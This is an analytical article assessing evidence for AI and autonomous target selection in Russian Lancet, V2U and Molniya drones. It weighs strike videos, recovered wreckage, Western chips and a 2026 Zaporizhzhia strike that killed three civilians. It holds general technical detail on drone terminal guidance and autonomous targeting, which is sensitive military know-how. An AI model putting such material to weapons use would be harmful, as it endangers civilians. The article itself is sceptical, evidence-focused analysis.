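A trained recogniser has learned what rocket launchers look like from many labelled pictures. It can draw the box because the object looks like a rocket launcher, and if the launcher goes out of view, the recogniser may find it again.

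**A pilot with an aid** flies the drone by hand the whole way. Software of either kind only highlights the vehicle to help the pilot see it.

| Behind the box | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Simple tracker that steers | The lock works on any object the operator frames. It slips onto nearby clutter when something blocks the view. |
| Trained recogniser that steers | The display names vehicle types correctly in many videos. A recovered computer holds a trained model and its list of categories. |
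| Pilot with an aid | Recordings of the radio link show steering commands until impact. The drone misses when jammers cut the link. |

None of these is autonomous target selection. To establish autonomous selection, an analyst would need to know whether a person had placed the box on the launcher or had only sent the drone to the area. An unedited recording from launch to impact would help a great deal, especially with a log of the operator's commands, but released clips are usually much shorter.

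The modest explanation involves technology that is ordinary in Ukrainian products. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had sold more than 15,000 copies of software that lets a pilot select a target on the drone's camera, after which the drone flies the rest of the way itself.

### Debris, and a possible recall

A video from late January 2024 is more informative because the attack went wrong. According to ISW, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A simple tracker could make this mistake if the debris briefly matched the stored image patch better than the vehicle did, though trained recognisers make odd errors too. The miss is evidence that the steering worked badly, but it is also arguably better evidence of automatic steering than a hit would have been, because a pilot with a good picture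 and a working link would be unlikely to turn away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris.

Within weeks, the sceptics' doubts seemed to be confirmed. In February 2024 Stacie Pettyjohn, who directed the defence programme at CNAS, judged that both sides' use of AI to improve their drones' aim was probably limited, and called the Lancet's advertised ability to identify and engage targets by itself "unverified". The journalist David Hambling then noticed that the box and the "target locked" message seemed to have vanished from about two weeks of Lancet videos. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it.

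Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reports several experts' responses to this theory. Bendett replied, "I think it's accurate," and Pettyjohn found it plausible. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thought it looked about right but doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

These opinions are not fully independent, because Hambling had interviewed Bendett for his article and Pettyjohn cited Bendett and Edmonds to support her general view of Russian industry. Two weeks of selected clips are also weak evidence of a recall. For example, operators might have hidden the display, or units with older drones might have posted more clips in those two weeks.

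By 1 March the display had changed again. SOFX's *Advancements in autonomous warfare show Russian kamikaze drone targeting with AI* reported that Lancet videos now showed the names of vehicle types instead of the generic lock message. If there was a recall, it was short. The names suggest a trained recogniser rather than a simple tracker, but they don't show whether the operator or the software chose the vehicle.

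Some machine vision was probably real, although the advertised autonomy was unverified. In February 2024 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised a Ukrainian equivalent of the Lancet with machine vision, so at least one senior Ukrainian official took the feature seriously. But in June 2025 ISW said drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart without human help. It also noted that the Lancet videos did not show the drones going after camouflaged targets. Russia had meanwhile expanded its use of fibre-optic drones, which solved much of the jamming problem without AI because they receive commands through a cable that jammers cannot affect.

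### What the videos leave out

Nearly all the strike videos that either side releases show successes. CNAS warned that they are not a representative sample, because outsiders do not know how many attempts failed. If Russian channels post 100 videos of Lancets hitting vehicles, those hits could have taken 120 launches or 1,000. An analyst can use the videos to establish that the Lancet sometimes hits, but not to calculate its hit rate or compare the rates with and without AI.

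Even when a video shows a hit, the target may not have been destroyed. *Spiking The Guns* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Ukrainian officer who had several times seen his gun "destroyed" online while it still worked.

Sometimes the caption on a strike video is false. In June 2023 the Russian Embassy in Washington announced that Russian forces had "annihilated" eight German-made Leopard tanks, and the Defence Ministry posted helicopter footage to support the claim. Biesecker (2023), in *Russia claims it blew up 8 Leopard tanks in Ukraine*, reported the Associated Press's analysis of the footage. The vehicle the missile hit had four large wheels and stood high off the ground, whereas a Leopard is low and runs on tracks. It was probably a crop sprayer, a kind of tractor, parked near two combine harvesters. All three appeared black in the thermal footage, which meant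 their engines were cold. The episode did not involve AI, and the crew may have made an honest mistake, but it is still a reason not to trust the ministry's word on what a video shows.

Since the summer of 2026, analysts have also had to check whether the videos are real. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counted at least 35 videos from June to August that Russian sources had probably altered with AI. Most purported to show soldiers raising flags in places that Russia had not captured. Detection software flagged at least ten of the 35 with high confidence. The makers often inserted soldiers into real footage of the place, so the usual check of matching the landscape to a map confirmed the location but did not reveal the forgery.

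The institute attributed most of this to military bloggers and certain units rather than to a central programme, and one regimental commander reportedly lost his post over it. Its examples show flag-raisings, not Lancet strikes. But a green box is easier to add to a video than a convincing soldier, so an on-screen display is now weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

### The Lancet in 2026

The best recent evidence of AI in the Lancet comes from one of its operators. In an interview that CSIS cites, he said he could switch on a terminal guidance aid called "Ira" in the last part of an attack, and that it "takes over and does the job", even against fast-moving armoured vehicles.

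CSIS found no military product called Ira, but Zala sells software called IRRA that analyses video on board its civilian drones and marks things such as fires and faults in energy infrastructure. CSIS infers that the Lancet uses the same software. The evidence is mostly a similar name and a shared manufacturer, so the match is likely but not certain. If CSIS is right, Zala eventually used its civilian image recognition in a weapon, which Allen had found no evidence of in 2022.

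People are involved in the rest of the attack. A reconnaissance drone finds a possible target and sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and sends its coordinates and some images to the Lancet.

Zala has since claimed that Lancets have also hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, including the Magura V7, which reportedly carries anti-aircraft missiles. A small, fast boat would be a hard test for automatic guidance. But Ukrainian technical specialists who talked to CSIS about the strike footage doubted that software had flown the final approach, because the manoeuvres looked more like a person steering. Their judgement is based on video released by Russia, and a good guidance program might fly more like a human than they expect. The Lancet may have hit the boat even if AI played no part.

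In March 2026 a Lancet came down in Kyiv, far from the drone's usual targets near the front. A pilot may still have been controlling it. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* explains that relay drones can extend the current model's range to 100 kilometres and sometimes more by passing on the radio signal. The article includes a photograph of debris in Kyiv with "AI tags" on board, but does not explain what the tags did.

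Euromaidan Press' *GUR* reports a fuller account that Ukraine's military intelligence agency gave on 23 March. The agency said that pilots must still steer the Lancet in real time, but that the Russians were "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance" into it and a smaller relative, the Scalpel. It said the AI modules were based on the Nvidia Jetson, a small computer common in robotics. The agency wants tighter sanctions on such parts, which gives it a reason to stress the foreign chips. It has no obvious reason to play down the Lancet's autonomy, so its remark about pilots deserves some weight.

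That remark is hard to reconcile with the operator's account, because he described an aid that already takes over at the end of the flight, while the agency described guidance that Russia was still trying to introduce. They may have been talking about different versions of the drone, or the agency may have meant something more ambitious than terminal guidance. Neither described a Lancet that searches for its own targets, which Zala had promised in its English press release nearly seven years earlier.

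## Wreckage: the V2U, the Molniya and the Zaporizhzhia strike

A drone that comes down without exploding is better evidence than a strike video, because investigators can look inside it for the parts a pilot would need. A pilot needs a link, by radio, mobile phone network or cable, to see pictures from the drone's camera and send commands. If the drone has a camera and a computer but no such link, nobody could have steered it at the end of its flight.

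This rules out a pilot, but not a target that the crew chose before take-off. The computer doesn't settle the question either. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) describes a computer the size of a credit card that lets some Molniya and Geran drones navigate by camera, and adds that similar hardware can hold a drone on a target an operator has picked.

Investigators need more evidence to establish autonomous target selection. Software containing a list of the kinds of object to attack would be strong evidence, as would a flight in which a drone with no link to its crew hit something they could not have known about at launch, such as a moving truck.

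### The V2U

The V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. According to dev.ua (2025), Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist who now advises President Zelensky, said it was first used in Sumy in February 2025. Bendett told International Policy Digest that the Russians do not publicly acknowledge the drone and that most of what is known about it comes from Ukrainian sources. There are therefore no official Russian claims about the V2U to assess, and little Russian evidence to check the Ukrainian account against.

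The best evidence in CSIS's 2026 study comes from the wreckage of V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted. Those from June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link. The V2U's computer was powerful enough to recognise objects in video and reportedly ran a neural network trained to find vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

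"Likely" seems about right. CSIS does not say how many drones the Ukrainians examined in either period, so the modems may have disappeared from all V2Us or only some. A reconnaissance version also exists, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. It could do without a modem because it brings its pictures home. A V2U with a warhead and no modem is much stronger evidence, but CSIS does not specify which version the autumn drones were.

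Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government, which is a reason for some caution. But she earlier thought that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine, as Nover reported in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

### Seven drones and their painted wings

CSIS also describes how seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose their own targets and made decisions as a group.

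The date counts against that reading. The attack happened before the June and July interceptions, when V2Us still had modems, and in the same month Beskrestnov said that the drone was "controlled via LTE mobile networks". An operator could have noticed the vehicles on the camera feed and redirected the drones. A pilot would circle to get a better look, but a drone would also circle if its crew had programmed it to wait. CSIS does not explain how anyone knew the planned route. If investigators read it from a recovered computer, that would establish that the drones changed course, but not whether an operator or the software made the change.

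In June 2025 ISW relayed reports of a Russian drone, evidently the V2U, that selected its own targets and needed no operator to approve the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. Other accounts described the early V2U as remotely controlled. The drone may have had both modes, with a modem for supervision and software that could act alone. The May attack could then have been autonomous, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence from the autumn wreckage.

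The evidence for swarming is weaker still. ISW reported that a Ukrainian specialist had seen six of the drones on 18 May 2025 with wings of different colours, supposedly so that they could recognise each other. CSIS goes further, describing groups of six or seven drones that fly at staggered heights, keep each other in view, scatter when air defences hit one of them, and regroup. CSIS says in its case study that the role of the wing marks is an inference and cannot be confirmed, but lists the marks among observed behaviour in its executive summary without that warning.

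The colours could have a more ordinary purpose, such as helping the ground crew match each drone to its mission. Drones with modems might also have coordinated through the phone network. Either software trained to recognise the wing marks or footage of unmarked drones failing to regroup would be good evidence for CSIS's theory.

### The Molniya

The Molniya is far more common than the V2U, and its standard versions are much less autonomous. It is made of foam and plywood, and is one of the cheap drones that volunteers designed and the state later mass-produced. The first reports of its use date from May 2024.

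By April 2026, according to CSIS, all the mass-produced versions had basic AI for terminal guidance. The software follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator has locked onto, but does not distinguish a tank from a tractor. A simple tracker that works the same way may explain the box in the Lancet videos.

Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Beskrestnov identified the feature in October 2025 from footage the Ukrainians had intercepted. The footage is better evidence than a clip from a Russian channel because Russia did not select it. The interception also implies that those drones were sending video to someone.

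The Molniya's main advantage is its price. It reportedly cost about $300 at first, and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link for reconnaissance. A Lancet is estimated to cost around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. Even if every Molniya had cost $5,000, together they would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. So by late 2025, a Russian "AI drone" was more likely to be a cheap aircraft following a target a person had chosen than anything like the V2U.

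A Molniya found without a radio may still have had a pilot. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russian forces had begun steering some Molniyas through fibre-optic cables. One Russian blogger said the cables could reach 20 kilometres, and another said 40.

### American chips in Russian drones

Sanctions were one of the better reasons to doubt that Russia could put much AI into its weapons, and CNAS argued in 2024 that they were holding it back to some extent. The wreckage partly weakens that argument. CSIS searched a database of foreign parts that Ukraine's military intelligence agency had found in Russian weapons, and identified 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made 69% of the memory units, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

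These percentages are based on where the manufacturers have their headquarters, so they are weak evidence of who sold the parts to Russia. CSIS names China as the main channel for Western components now reaching Russia. Bendett adds Turkey, the Gulf states and Central Asia, and calls Russia's access to microelectronics "quite resilient".

The 705 parts also do not measure how much AI Russia has fielded. CSIS counted every processor that could theoretically run AI software, and the sensors it counted include ordinary ones that keep a drone level. CSIS acknowledges that the parts do not prove autonomy. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin, the type of Nvidia computer also used in the V2U, inside a new Russian cruise missile. Компьютерное Обозрение's *У новій російській ракеті “монохром” виявили Nvidia Jetson* (2026) reported only that this might indicate the use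 of AI, and the chip alone does not support a stronger conclusion.

Still, the argument that Russia couldn't get the hardware was wrong. Sanctions may affect the hardware's cost more than its availability. The Nvidia computer normally sells for a few hundred dollars, about as much as a whole early Molniya, so fitting one could double the price of the cheapest drones even before a reseller's markup.

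### The strike of 6 July 2026

Russia seems to have decided the extra cost was worth it. On 3 July 2026, DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers against the city of Zaporizhzhia.

Three days later a Molniya flew towards a gas station in the city, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

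According to the Ukrainian officials and experts Kramer interviewed, people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Near the station, its software would then choose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. No person would approve the choice. This is autonomous target selection, though within a small area that people had picked. Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

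Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, explains why the Ukrainians ruled out a pilot. The drone was one of about six flying together, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. A pilot needs video from the drone, so radio silence is good evidence that nobody was flying it by radio. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also be silent, but neither Kramer nor Meduza mentions a cable.

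The strongest evidence came from the computer's memory, which was not encrypted. Officials said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. They were lucky to be able to read it. In an interview that RT quotes, Beskrestnov said most of the data on downed Molniyas is encrypted, but in the data he could read he saw categories such as "tank", "car" and "locomotive".

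Outsiders have checked only part of this account.

| Finding | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The crew programmed the drone to fly to the gas station | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| It had no antenna, and the group sent no radio signals | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
| Its software had learned to recognise propane tanks | Ukrainian officials, from the recovered code |
| Two other Russian drones contained Nvidia computers | Times reporters, who photographed them, and Nvidia, which identified the model |

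Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin, but not what the computers were doing. The photographs were not of the drone that killed the three people, and the Times article does not show that drone's wreckage. It is also slightly unclear whether the memory officials read came from the same drone or from another in the attack. None of this makes the Ukrainian account unlikely. Officials had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and they said Russia had been testing these drones on the city since May. But the central claim, that software was meant to make the final choice, depends on code that only the Ukrainians are known to have examined.

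The crash is poor evidence that the software worked. The drone never reached the propane tanks, and Kramer does not say why it hit the wall. It may have miscalculated its position or failed to detect the wall in time. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have crashed in the same place. As far as anyone knows, the software did not select the three victims. They died because people sent an explosive drone into a city, aimed it at a civilian gas station and left nobody able to call it off.

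Local air defence officials said the drones had been attacking pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that the reason for this choice of targets is unclear. V2Us also attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026). One possible reason is the shortage of training images that Gregory Allen described in 2022. Gas stations don't move, look much alike and aren't camouflaged, so they are much easier to learn to recognise than tanks.

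Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Three months before the strike, she had written in a study that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The two statements are compatible if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the drone's role well enough. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) called the drone "fully autonomous", which leaves out that people had chosen the gas station.

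Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the former defence minister, told the Times that Ukrainian forces were trying out AI that selects its own targets in Crimea. No deaths have been reported from those tests.

### How far has Russia come?

ISW's 2025 verdict that the AI revolution was "not here yet" was about scale, not a denial that autonomous drones existed. The same report described the drones with coloured wings. ISW expected both armies to start with specific tasks, such as striking certain kinds of target, and the Zaporizhzhia strike fits that forecast rather well.

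Kateryna Stepanenko, who wrote the report, was later more definite. In Euromaidan Press' article on killer robots, which does not mention the July strike, she said automatic decision-making was "still missing" and Russian operators still had to determine the target. A Ukrainian drone developer disagreed in the same article. He said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and he expected that to change within 18 months. If the Ukrainian findings about the Molniya are correct, the developer was closer to the truth.

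Bendett's doubts in late 2025 were about performance. Citing Ukrainian reports, he said that AI-enabled drones did not always adapt quickly to even small changes on the battlefield, where a person's intuition often worked better. The evidence since then mostly supports him. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see. On the Russian side, drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said in November 2026 that AI could not yet replace an experienced pilot in searching for camouflaged targets. Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026) reports his view that software could recognise a vehicle, but a person could use indirect signs to work out where one was hiding. Beskrestnov is more impressed, and told Espreso that such algorithms often spot camouflaged objects better than the human eye.

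Poor performance may not deter an army with plenty of cheap drones. Molfar and AIN argue that even a 25% error rate would not matter much to Russia if it launched enough of them. Those errors endanger people living near the targets, as in Zaporizhzhia, where the Molniya missed its target and killed three people. This is one way to understand Anna Nadibaidze's position on Meduza's podcast in November 2026 that Russia trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat.

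Beskrestnov's claim that Russia has moved ahead is narrower than RT made it sound. RT opened its report by saying that Russia had "significantly" overtaken Ukraine in AI for drones. In the original interview, with the Ukrainian technology outlet DOU, Beskrestnov said that Ukraine had been the first to use AI to search for targets in images from reconnaissance drones and had working prototypes of AI strike drones. *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* summarises his argument as being that Russia led in putting neural networks on board strike drones and producing them in quantity. "They put AI on the cheapest Russian drone, across the entire frontline," he said, and Ukraine had no equally cheap drone to put it on.

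NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* reports that Beskrestnov said the day after the strike that Russia was using AI on ordinary Molniyas on all fronts and that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month. That is nearly fourteen times the number of Molniya-2 launches reported for September 2025. Production may have grown enormously, or the two figures may count different things. The 30,000 figure covers all Molniyas, including those that only follow a target a pilot has marked.

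Kramer's sources called the targeting system experimental, whereas Beskrestnov describes it as already in serial use. A count of downed Molniyas that had no link to a pilot and carried software to find their own targets would largely settle the question. Ukrainian investigators are best placed to make that count, but most of the memory is encrypted, so even they may not know the answer.
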